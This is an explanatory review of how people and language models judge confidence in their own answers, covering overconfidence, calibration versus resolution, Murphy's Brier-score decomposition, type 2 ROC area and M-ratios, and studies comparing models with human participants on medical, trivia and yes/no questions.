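# Human patterns of over- and underconfidence in language models

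## Confidence judgments in people and in language models

A confidence judgment is an estimate of the probability that one's own answer is, or will be, correct. Psychologists have collected such judgments from people for about half a century, mostly with quizzes, and have found that people misjudge themselves in fairly regular ways. Since about 2022, researchers have also asked for confidence judgments from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have found some of the same errors.

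Suppose someone takes a ten-question quiz, and next to each answer she writes the chance, in her view, that the answer is right.

| Question | Her answer | Her confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris | 100% | yes |
| Chemical symbol for gold | Au | 95% | yes |
| Painter of *Guernica* | Picasso | 90% | yes |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | 90% | no (Canberra) |
| Year the Berlin Wall fell | 1989 | 80% | yes |
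| Bones in an adult human body | 206 | 80% | yes |
| Author of *Frankenstein* | Bram Stoker | 70% | no (Mary Shelley) |
| Element with atomic number 6 | carbon | 60% | yes |
| Year the French Revolution began | 1799 | 50% | no (1789) |
| Capital of Kazakhstan | Almaty | 35% | no (Astana) |

Before she sees any marks, she also guesses her total score: five out of ten.

She got six right, so her accuracy is 60%. Her ten percentages average 75%. Her overconfidence is the difference:

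overconfidence = mean confidence − share of answers correct = 75% − 60% = +15 percentage points

A negative result would mean underconfidence. She is overconfident on individual questions, but she underestimated herself on the quiz as a whole, guessing one too low for her total score. A psychologist could report either result, depending on whether they asked for her confidence in each answer or her guess at the total.

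Her 90% for Sydney doesn't by itself show overconfidence, since one in ten of the answers that deserve 90% confidence will be wrong. Ten questions are also very few, and two more lucky answers would have made her slightly underconfident. Because the score compares two averages, she could have assigned the same ten percentages to different answers and still scored +15. Researchers therefore separately measure calibration (whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time) and resolution (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones).

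Measured accuracy can also be wrong, which matters a lot for language models because a program usually marks their answers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, 100 trivia questions and checked by hand every answer the program had marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's turned out to be right. The program had treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers, for example. When a model is confident in a right answer that is marked wrong, the result looks just like overconfidence. In larger experiments, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that requiring an exact match with the reference answer, instead of a looser one, lowered measured accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average. The models' stated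 confidence stayed the same, so their measured overconfidence rose by the same amount.

### Ways of asking people

Psychologists mostly measure people's confidence one question at a time. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, reviewed the research on people and found that about 74% of studies of overestimation used this method. Their example is a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, who asked people whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how likely they were to have answered correctly, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Participants' confidence systematically exceeded their accuracy.

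Moore and Healy object to this method. A confidence rating that is too high could mean that a person overrates her performance or that she is too sure of whatever she happens to believe, and questions with two options can't distinguish these explanations. Distinguishing them would require people who are *too sure that they did badly*, but someone who feels sure that "precious stone" is wrong will answer "liqueur". Asking for an estimate of the total score mostly avoids the problem, since a person can be convinced that she failed a test she passed.

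Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, asked for both kinds of judgment. Fifty-nine students in Heidelberg answered ten general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence after each one, and at the end estimated how many they had got right. On average they estimated 5.92 and got 6.64, a slight underestimate. The same students also did three trick problems, where a wrong answer comes to mind immediately. There they estimated 2.41 and got 1.86, an overestimate. The two tests were about equally hard for them (66% and 62% correct), so difficulty can't explain the change from underestimation to overestimation. The ratings after each question were on a scale from 1 to 9 and aren't probabilities. They can show whether people feel surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, but subtracting accuracy from them doesn't give an overconfidence score.

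People's confidence also depends on when they are asked. Before a quiz, a person can estimate her score only from her general idea of such quizzes and of herself. Afterwards she also has what Moore and Healy describe as a gut feeling about how it went, which carries information about her real score but also a good deal of noise. A psychologist who asks at both points can see how much taking the quiz changed her estimate.

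The judgments described so far are absolute, such as how many questions you got right or how likely an answer is to be correct. Psychologists also ask people to compare themselves with others. Moore and Healy use *overestimation* for thinking you scored five when you scored three, and *overplacement* for thinking you came top of the class when half the class beat you. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but think they did worse than everyone else. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, the average student saw a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, although the other student presumably knew nothing about them either. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate their scores but think they did better than others. Moore and Healy also distinguish *overprecision*, which is too much certainty in a belief. For example, when people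 give a range that they are 90% sure contains a quantity such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the true value less than half the time.

The overconfidence score captures only the absolute kind of error. It also treats every gap between confidence and accuracy as a mistake, but Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that apparent over- or underconfidence can be the best policy for someone whose rewards depend on, for example, avoiding confident errors above all else.

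### Three ways of obtaining a model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a program then picks one. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is, as they would ask a person, but they can also read these probabilities or run the same question many times, which psychologists can't do with people.

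**Stated confidence** is the confidence a model reports when asked. One common prompt, which Kim and Kang took from earlier work, asks the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is right. Other researchers ask for a phrase instead. For example, the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model a question and its own earlier answer, then offers ten labels, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) through "Highly likely" (0.8–0.9) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

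A model's stated confidence can depend on how it is requested. When Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek give its confidence along with its answer, its average confidence was within three percentage points of its accuracy. When they asked about the same answers in a second, separate request, its confidence averaged 78% against an accuracy of 91%, which is clear underconfidence. This was one model on 99 questions, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight, but the difference suggests that a model's confidence shouldn't be treated as a single quantity. Stated confidence also doesn't have to behave like a probability. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, collected models' confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the four numbers should add up to 100%.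 Depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when it presented the answer as the user's.

**Token probability** measures confidence without asking the model to state it. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher takes the probability that the model gives to the letter of its chosen option. For a longer answer, researchers usually take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers don't score low just for being long. An answer with two tokens of probability 0.9 and 0.4 scores the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, which is 0.6.

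The probability a model assigns to its answer is in a sense a more direct view of its uncertainty, but that uncertainty is about which words come next. A model that is certain of a fact may still split its probability between two ways of wording it. The probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang tested this on five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and four sets of questions, keeping every answer fixed and changing only what came before it. The answers had a mean score of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt that had originally produced them. The scores after the bare question made the models look underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, while the scores after the full prompt made them look overconfident in all 20.

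**Agreement among repeated answers** measures confidence without asking the model how confident it is or using its probabilities. The researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines confidence as the share of answers that match the most frequent one, so if seven out of ten answers are "Canberra", confidence is 0.7. The weakness of this method is that a model can make the same mistake every time. When Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each question, all three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

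These measures can give different results for the same question. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes asking DeepSeek-V3.1 whether looking straight ahead or into sunlight helps bring on a sneeze that won't come. The model repeatedly gave the correct answer, sunlight, so agreement was high. But its wording included hedges such as "I think" and "not completely confident", and a score based on the wording was much lower.

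An older example compares token probability with stated confidence. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the question "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?" with a list of options. The model chose "school" with a token probability of 0.99. When then asked to rate its confidence in that answer on a scale of phrases, it picked one that Kumar and colleagues count as 0.2. Both numbers are arguably defensible, because school is easily the best option on the list but nobody can know where a stranger met a friend.

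A model's stated confidence is the closest match to what psychologists collect from people, who have no output layer to read, so it is the natural measure for comparing the two, provided both get the same request. Findings about token probabilities may still be relevant to how a model arrives at its statements, but they aren't by themselves findings about confidence judgments of the kind people make.

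### Pre-training and post-training

A model's way of talking about its confidence has to come from its training, which has two main phases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that in pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, often trillions of tokens, and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The resulting model can continue a text but is not much use as an assistant until post-training. In that phase, developers first train it on examples of desired behavior, such as following instructions. They then typically tune it towards answers that human raters prefer, often using a second model that learns to predict the ratings, and for mathematics and code they reward answers that a program can verify.

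Pre-training and post-training could each shape the confidence a model states. The pre-training text is full of people saying how sure they are. In post-training, raters may discourage models from admitting doubt. Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that people give lower ratings to answers that express uncertainty. Post-training can also change token probabilities. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) followed two early open models through post-training and found that training on preference data raised the probability they gave to their chosen options, regardless of how their accuracy changed. Developers have since changed their training methods.

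### Four patterns and three explanations

Four patterns in people's judgments matter most for the comparison with models. People are overconfident on average when questions are difficult. In the hard-easy effect, this overconfidence shrinks as questions get easier and can turn into underconfidence. In the Dunning-Kruger pattern, weaker performers overestimate their performance more than stronger performers do. After doing a task, people revise their estimate of how well they did, but according to Moore and Healy, the new estimate typically falls between their earlier expectation and their actual score.

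If a model shows one of these human patterns, there are at least three possible explanations. The statistical explanation is that the pattern appears in any answerer whose confidence tracks accuracy imperfectly, regardless of how it works internally. The imitation explanation is that models reproduce how people write about confidence. The shared-mechanism explanation is that models and people compute confidence in a similar way, for instance by checking whether several candidate answers agree.

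## Calibration and resolution

Suppose two answerers, A and B, take the same long quiz and each get 70% of it right. A puts 70% confidence on every answer. B puts 100% confidence on six answers in every ten, and 90% of those are right. B puts 80% confidence on the rest, and only 40% of those are right.

A's overconfidence is zero. B's mean confidence is 92%, which makes it overconfident by 22 percentage points. B's confidence is still more useful, because anyone who has seen B's record knows to trust the answers marked 100% and check the ones marked 80%, whereas A's confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

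A is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, while B is badly calibrated but has a fair amount of resolution. Weather forecasters faced this problem long ago, because a forecaster who gave the long-run average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated but useless. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that exactly separates calibration from resolution.

### Murphy's decomposition

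The formula starts from the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. The score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who puts 50% on every answer scores 0.25, and someone who puts 100% on every right answer and 0% on every wrong one scores 0.

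Now sort the answers into groups by confidence, so that all the 80% answers are together, and so on. Then:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + outcome uncertainty

- miscalibration = the sum, over groups, of (the group's share of all answers) × (its confidence − its accuracy)²
- resolution = the sum, over groups, of (the group's share of all answers) × (its accuracy − overall accuracy)²
- outcome uncertainty = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy)

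This works because each group's average squared error is the squared gap between its confidence and its accuracy, plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is the scatter that remains because some of its answers are right and others wrong. If all groups were equally accurate, this scatter would average out to the outcome uncertainty. When their accuracies differ, the average is smaller by exactly the resolution.

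For B, miscalibration is 0.6 × (1.0 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.006 + 0.064 = 0.07. Resolution is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.024 + 0.036 = 0.06. Outcome uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both answerers, since they are equally accurate.

| | A | B | B with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence levels | 70% | 100% and 80% | 90% and 40% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | +22 points | 0 |
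| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

B starts with a slightly worse Brier score than A, but this is easy to fix. Replacing B's "100%" with "90%" and its "80%" with "40%" lowers its score to 0.15. Relabelling can't do the same for A, because A has only one label.

The fix works because the confidence numbers appear only in the miscalibration term. Resolution depends on which answers share a group and how many of them are right, and changing a group's label changes neither. Murphy's resolution would stay the same even if B's two labels were swapped, but the ranking measures described below would change, so for them the new labels have to keep the old order. Relabelling does destroy resolution when it merges groups. If all of B's answers were labelled 70%, B would become identical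 to A.

Removing the average overconfidence isn't enough, either. If B lowered every label by 22 points, the labels would be 78% and 58%, and its average overconfidence would be zero. But 78% would be too low for the good answers and 58% too high for the bad ones, so about 0.02 of miscalibration would remain.

Psychologists often call resolution *metacognitive sensitivity*. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that developers can often repair a model's calibration after training, for instance with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from the model's raw confidence to its chance of being right. Improving its sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training. I would add that, by the arithmetic, the repair holds only while answers at each confidence level stay as accurate as they were when the curve was fitted. If the next quiz is harder, and B's best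 answers are right 70% of the time instead of 90%, the new labels are wrong too.

Li and Steyvers also work out how much resolution helps a person who takes advice from an AI system. To illustrate with A and B, suppose the person would get 60% of any group of questions right on her own. If A advises her, she should always follow it, which gives 70%. If B advises her, she should follow the answers marked 100% and use her own judgment on the rest, which gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. B could help more than A even if it were less accurate. If B's two groups of answers were right only 85% and 35% of the time, B's accuracy would be 65%, but the person would still reach 75%. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion scenario. They then had 110 people judge which color was most common among moving dots, with predictions and confidence scores from an AI assistant. People made better decisions when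 the assistant's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply.

### What the usual measures mix together

The Brier score is a poor summary for comparing confidence judgments because it combines calibration and resolution with the answerer's accuracy. Researchers have several alternatives, but each can be misleading.

Expected calibration error is the most common measure of calibration for language models. To compute it, a researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of answers. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.22 for B and zero for A, so a researcher who looked only at this number would prefer A. The bins can also hide errors. Suppose a bin runs from 80% to 90% and holds equal numbers of 80% answers that are right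 90% of the time and 90% answers that are right 80% of the time. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so its measured error is zero.

Calibration error also depends on accuracy. A model that gives 95% confidence to every answer has an error of 5 points on a test where it gets 90% right, and 35 points on a test where it gets 60% right. In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues object to calibration measures because a model's metacognition will look good on easy tasks and poor on hard ones.

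The usual measure of resolution is the area under the type 2 ROC curve, where the type 1 judgment is the answer and the type 2 judgment is the confidence in it. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Out of 100 answers, B has 54 right and 6 wrong at 100% confidence, and 16 right and 24 wrong at 80%. That makes 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs and lower confidence in 16 × 6 = 96, and the other 708 are ties. B's area is therefore (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79. All of A's pairs are ties, so A's area is 0.50, the same as guessing.

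Goodman-Kruskal gamma, an older correlation measure, uses the same pairs but ignores ties, which gives (1,296 − 96) / (1,296 + 96) = 0.86. Gamma can be very misleading when an answerer gives nearly everything the same confidence. Suppose someone gets 70 of 100 answers right and puts 100% on all of them except three wrong ones, which get 90%. Gamma is a perfect 1, because no wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one. The ROC area is 0.55, which better describes someone who was fully confident in 27 of 30 errors.

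The ROC area has a subtler problem, which is that it tends to rise with ability at the task. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for perception experiments, explains why. Take a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence gives the answerer some amount of evidence, a point on a line. Positive sentences land further to the right on average, both kinds scatter around their averages in a bell curve, and the answerer says "positive" whenever the evidence falls to the right of some cut-off. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

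d′ = z(share of positive sentences called positive) − z(share of negative sentences called positive)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. With proportions of 84% and 16%, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2.

A sensible answerer is more confident when the evidence is far from the cut-off. When d′ is large, most right answers are far from the cut-off and most errors are close to it, so confidence separates them well. When d′ is small, right answers and errors both tend to be close to the cut-off, so confidence separates them less well. Even with no change in self-knowledge, the ROC area of an answerer who favours neither option and uses all the evidence rises from about 0.66 when d′ is 1 (69% right) to about 0.90 when d′ is 3 (93% right).

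Meta-d′ is meant to correct for this. It is the d′ that an ideal answerer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. At 1, the confidence ratings contain all the information that went into the answers, and at 0.5 a good part of it has been lost. The method assumes a real choice between two alternatives and bell curves of equal width. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, recommend the ratio for two-choice tasks but acknowledge recent evidence that it isn't fully independent of ability or of the general level of confidence. Wang and colleagues instead score a model by the difference between its actual d′ and the d′ that its confidence ratings would require.

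### Stated confidence in medical exams

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration and resolution in nine models, using 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The researchers prompted each model for the letter of the correct answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and also recorded the letter's token probability. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranged in accuracy from 56.5% for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 89% for GPT-4o.

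Typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model, and stated confidence was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5, with an area of 0.52, gave confidence above the most favorable cut-off on 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. Token probabilities did much better, with areas from 0.70 to 0.87. The difference was largest for Llama 3.1-70b, at 0.58 for stated confidence and 0.84 for token probability. When the token probability of its chosen letter was above 99%, the model was right 96% of the time, compared with 59% otherwise. Its output layer therefore held a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but its stated confidence reflected very little of it.

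Token probabilities had better resolution than stated confidence but, like stated confidence, were generally too high. For some of the larger models, stated confidence had the smaller calibration error.

In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, outcome uncertainty is the score a model would get by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every answer. For GPT-4o this was 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.10. Its stated confidence also scored 0.10, so a constant confidence of 89% would have done about as well. Its token probabilities scored 0.09, only slightly better despite their much larger ROC area, presumably because miscalibration offset most of the gain. Phi-3-Mini's stated confidence scored 0.42, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored with a constant confidence of 56.5%.

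Bentegeac and colleagues also found that the ROC areas rose with the models' accuracy, and they suggest that stronger models are better at identifying what they don't know. They may be right, but ROC areas tend to rise with ability anyway, and the study has no measure that corrects for this.

### Underconfident but informative

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026), a small pilot study, found nearly the opposite of what the medical exam results might suggest, which is that models' stated confidence is always too high and nearly useless. Nazzal wrote 45 short synthetic case descriptions of patients with either probable Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive trouble from depression, and varied how strongly the evidence favored one diagnosis. Some cases contained conflicting evidence, and some left out important information. The main model, gpt-4.1-nano,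 gave a diagnosis and a confidence for each case in each of three prompt formats.

gpt-4.1-nano was right on 93.5% of the 108 trials that had a correct answer, but its mean confidence was 78.4%, so it was underconfident by about 15 points. Its ROC area was 0.876, far higher than any that Bentegeac and colleagues found for stated confidence. To check whether the model was merely more confident on easier cases, Nazzal adjusted for the strength and quality of the evidence and the prompt format. Confidence was still about 5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

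The Brier score was 0.077, whereas a constant confidence of 93.5% on every trial would have scored a better 0.061. This is another case where informative confidence scored worse than uninformative confidence because its overall level was wrong.

The model was underconfident overall, but it was 28 points overconfident in one kind of case. Missing information lowered its confidence by about 5 points, while conflicting information had no detectable effect. In moderately clear Alzheimer's cases with conflicting signs of depression, the model was right on only four of nine trials, but its confidence was still 73%.

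The study's main weakness is that it had only seven errors, five of them in that one condition. An ROC area that compares right answers with so few wrong ones could easily have come out differently. Nazzal's exploratory M-ratio of 0.31, from a d′ of 3.46 and a meta-d′ of 1.07, is even less reliable. An ideal answerer with a d′ of 1.07 would have an ROC area of only about 0.67, which is hard to reconcile with 0.876, and seven errors are too few to determine which figure is off.

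Nazzal ran four other OpenAI models on the same cases. GPT-5 had an area of 0.919 and gpt-5-nano had 0.644. The area for gpt-4.1-mini was 0.786, smaller than for gpt-4.1-nano, even though gpt-4.1-mini was more accurate. The area is undefined for GPT-5.5 because it made no errors to distinguish from correct answers. Its outcome uncertainty and resolution were both zero, so its whole Brier score of 0.063 was miscalibration, from being unsure of answers that were always right. As models improve, researchers will need harder questions to measure resolution.

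### Correcting for ability

Servajean and Servajean ran at least 10,000 trials per model and task to avoid a shortage of errors. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks, each with two possible answers: whether a sentence is positive or negative, whether it comes from speech or writing, and whether a "the" has been deleted from it. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

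| Task | Model | d′ | Type 2 ROC area | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
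| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All nine M-ratios are below 1, so every model lost some information between its answer and its confidence rating, though the models with the highest ratios lost little.

Judging by the ROC area, GPT-5's confidence was much more informative about sentiment (0.87) than about speech and writing (0.73). But across its three rows, its M-ratio hardly changed, while its d′ did. Across all nine rows, the ROC area and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. The ROC area and the M-ratio can also give opposite rankings. DeepSeek's confidence on sentiment has a larger area but a smaller M-ratio than Mistral's on speech and writing.

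Coarse ratings can also lower the area, because they create ties, which count as guesses. Mistral essentially used only two of the five ratings on the missing-"the" task, so its area of 0.55 there is probably due partly to ties and partly to low ability.

### Why Cacioli withdrew his M-ratios

The M-ratio requires a choice between two alternatives, and most questions people ask a language model don't offer one. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) originally reported M-ratios for four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using token probability to measure their confidence on 8,000 open-ended trivia and search questions. Cacioli withdrew the M-ratios in a later version.

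In the sentiment task, d′ measures how well a model tells positive sentences from negative ones. A model that answers a question with "Canberra" isn't telling two kinds of question apart, so there is nothing to compute d′ from. Applying the method anyway means treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds, with confidence as the rating. But d′ then measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is what meta-d′ is supposed to measure, so the ratio of the two comes out near 1. The remaining differences between models mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones, and had a rank correlation of 0.95 with a direct measure of that.

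Cacioli's replacement does not require a two-way choice. It measures how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right, as a fraction of the initial uncertainty. A scores 0 and B scores 0.24. The four models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on the trivia questions.

A second correction weakened the earlier results almost as much. The original marking program tended to miss correct answers inside longer sentences, and some models are wordier than others. With better marking, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence went from the most informative of the four models to the third most. The earlier version had reported a perfect inverse relationship between a model's accuracy and how informative its confidence was. With the corrected marks, the rank correlation is −0.80 for the trivia questions and zero for the search questions, and Cacioli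 no longer makes the claim. He also warns that some marking error remains.

If each model answers only the half of the trivia questions where it is most confident, the base version of Llama-3-8B goes from 48% to 74% correct, a gain of 26 points. Gemma-2, which had the highest accuracy and the least informative confidence, goes from 63% to 80%, a gain of 17 points. As expected, the model with better resolution gained more, though four models provide only modest evidence for a general rule.

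The withdrawal doesn't affect M-ratios from tasks with two real alternatives, such as those used by Servajean and Servajean and by Wang and colleagues. Nazzal's task, with its two diagnoses, is also unaffected, though its results are limited by having only seven errors. The withdrawal undermines M-ratios from open-ended questions, including Cacioli's own in another paper. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) ran one model twice on the same 3,000 trivia questions, storing the model's internal numbers less precisely in one run than in the other. Arts and literature had the lowest M-ratio of four subject areas in one run (0.61) and the highest in the other (1.54), and the two rankings were uncorrelated. The ranking by ROC area was identical in both runs, with arts first and science last. Cacioli had already concluded that the M-ratio ranking changed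 because of the division by d′, not because of any change in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. If d′ has no clear meaning for open-ended questions, there is even less reason to treat the M-ratio rankings as facts about the model.

For open-ended questions, then, claims that one model or subject has a higher M-ratio than another are unreliable. The ROC area is still usable for these questions if difficulty is about equal across the models or subjects being compared.

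### Comparing the levels with people

Cacioli cites studies that found a similar separation in people. The efficiency of their confidence judgments differs between subject areas and may not match how well they do the task. Those studies separate resolution from ability, not from calibration, but a person could also have good resolution without good calibration, or the reverse. Servajean and Servajean imagine a participant who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one, so she has perfect resolution but is extremely overconfident.

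Murphy's formula holds for any list of probabilities and outcomes, whether it comes from students, chatbots, weather services or a random number generator. Any forecaster can have good resolution and bad calibration, or the reverse, so finding either combination in a language model is no evidence that the model judges its confidence the way a person does.

If people and models answered the same questions, gave their confidence in response to the same request, and showed similar levels of overconfidence and similar M-ratios, the resemblance would at least need explaining. Servajean and Servajean tested no people, so there are no human M-ratios for the same sentences to compare with their range of 0.65 to 0.90.

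Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, showed 171 neuroscience experts and 15 models the same pairs of abstracts, one real and one with its results altered, and asked which was real. The experts got 63% right and the models 81%. Both were more often right when they were more confident, which Luo and colleagues call being "calibrated" but this report calls resolution. The researchers sorted each answerer's confidence from lowest to highest and checked that accuracy rose with it. Accuracy could rise in the same way for someone who was 40 points overconfident throughout. The experts rated their confidence, but the models' confidence was the difference in how improbable the two abstracts were to the model, which isn't a percentage and so can't be compared with accuracy to measure overconfidence. The study therefore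 can't show whether people and models were overconfident to the same degree.

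## Overconfidence on difficult questions

To find out whether language models are more or less overconfident than people, researchers have to ask both the same questions and have both state their confidence as a percentage. Few studies do this, and most of those measure confidence in single answers, which can't separate overestimation from overprecision, as Moore and Healy point out.

A model could underestimate its score and still be overprecise. Suppose it answers 55 of 100 exam questions correctly, but estimates its score at 50 and is 90% confident that the score is between 48 and 52. It has underestimated its score, and if its 90% ranges contain the actual score only half the time, it is also overprecise.

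Moore and Healy found that about 64% of the empirical studies on people examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and only 5% overplacement, the error of ranking oneself too high among others. People's overestimation reverses on easy tasks, but overprecision seems more persistent. Its size varies with how the question is asked, though Moore and Healy know of no way of asking that reverses it.

### The same problems for people and models

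In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) created 10,000 yes/no questions with known answers, designed to be unlikely to appear in models' training data. They started from Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. A logic program derived new facts by reversing, negating or chaining the old ones. For example, if Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami, then Murakami was influenced by Brautigan, and anything located in Kyoto is located in Japan. The researchers checked the relations by hand, kept 476 of them, and had GPT-4o phrase the derived facts as questions beginning "Is it true that".

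Five models answered every question, explained their reasoning, and stated the probability that each answer was correct. For comparison, 545 people recruited online each answered ten questions from a 2,000-question subset that the researchers had checked for ambiguity.

The payment scheme gave participants a reason to report their confidence honestly. A computer drew a random number from 0 to 100. When the number was below a participant's stated confidence, she won the prize if her answer was right. Otherwise, the number was her percentage chance of winning the prize. Someone who overstated her confidence would sometimes give up a lottery with better odds than her own answer.

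The table below gives the results on the 2,000 shared questions. The last column is the accuracy at 100% confidence, estimated from a straight-line fit.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Accuracy when 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | +4 points | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | +60 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | +26 | 84% |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | +15 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62% | 85% | +24 | 84% |
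| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 62% | 95% | +33 | 64% |

GPT-4o and the human participants were almost equally accurate, so the questions were about equally hard for both, but GPT-4o was far more overconfident. Even o1 was more overconfident than the participants, although it was much more accurate.

The figure for human overconfidence might be slightly too high. Sun and colleagues excluded 43 people who reported less than 50% confidence on at least half of their questions. Each question had only two possible answers, so confidence below 50% in the chosen one makes little sense. With those people included, the averages for the ten rounds imply overconfidence of only about 1 point.

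The models' measured overconfidence may also be too high. GPT-3.5 got 35% right where random guessing would get 50%, so something about the questions, or about the answers counted as correct, worked systematically against it. Ambiguous questions probably also inflated the results on the full set of 10,000, where o1 was 22 points overconfident and GPT-4o 30, compared with 15 and 26 on the checked subset. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the models had to argue for their answers before rating them and had no financial incentive to rate them honestly.

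Sun and colleagues also compared accuracy at different levels of confidence. For every 10-point fall in people's confidence, their accuracy fell by only about 5 points, so they were less overconfident when they were less sure. At 50% confidence they were slightly underconfident, with 54% of their answers correct. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 26 points for every 10-point fall in confidence. On the fitted line, GPT-4o is 16 points overconfident at 100% confidence and about 32 points overconfident at 90%, compared with 19 and 14 points for people. Unlike Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1 also became more overconfident as its confidence fell, though less steeply than GPT-4o and o1.

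Sun and colleagues interpret this to mean that models get worse at recognizing the limits of their knowledge as their uncertainty grows. A person who knows little Roman history can recognize that gap when asked about Roman emperors, but the researchers suggest that a model has no way to tell what its training left out.

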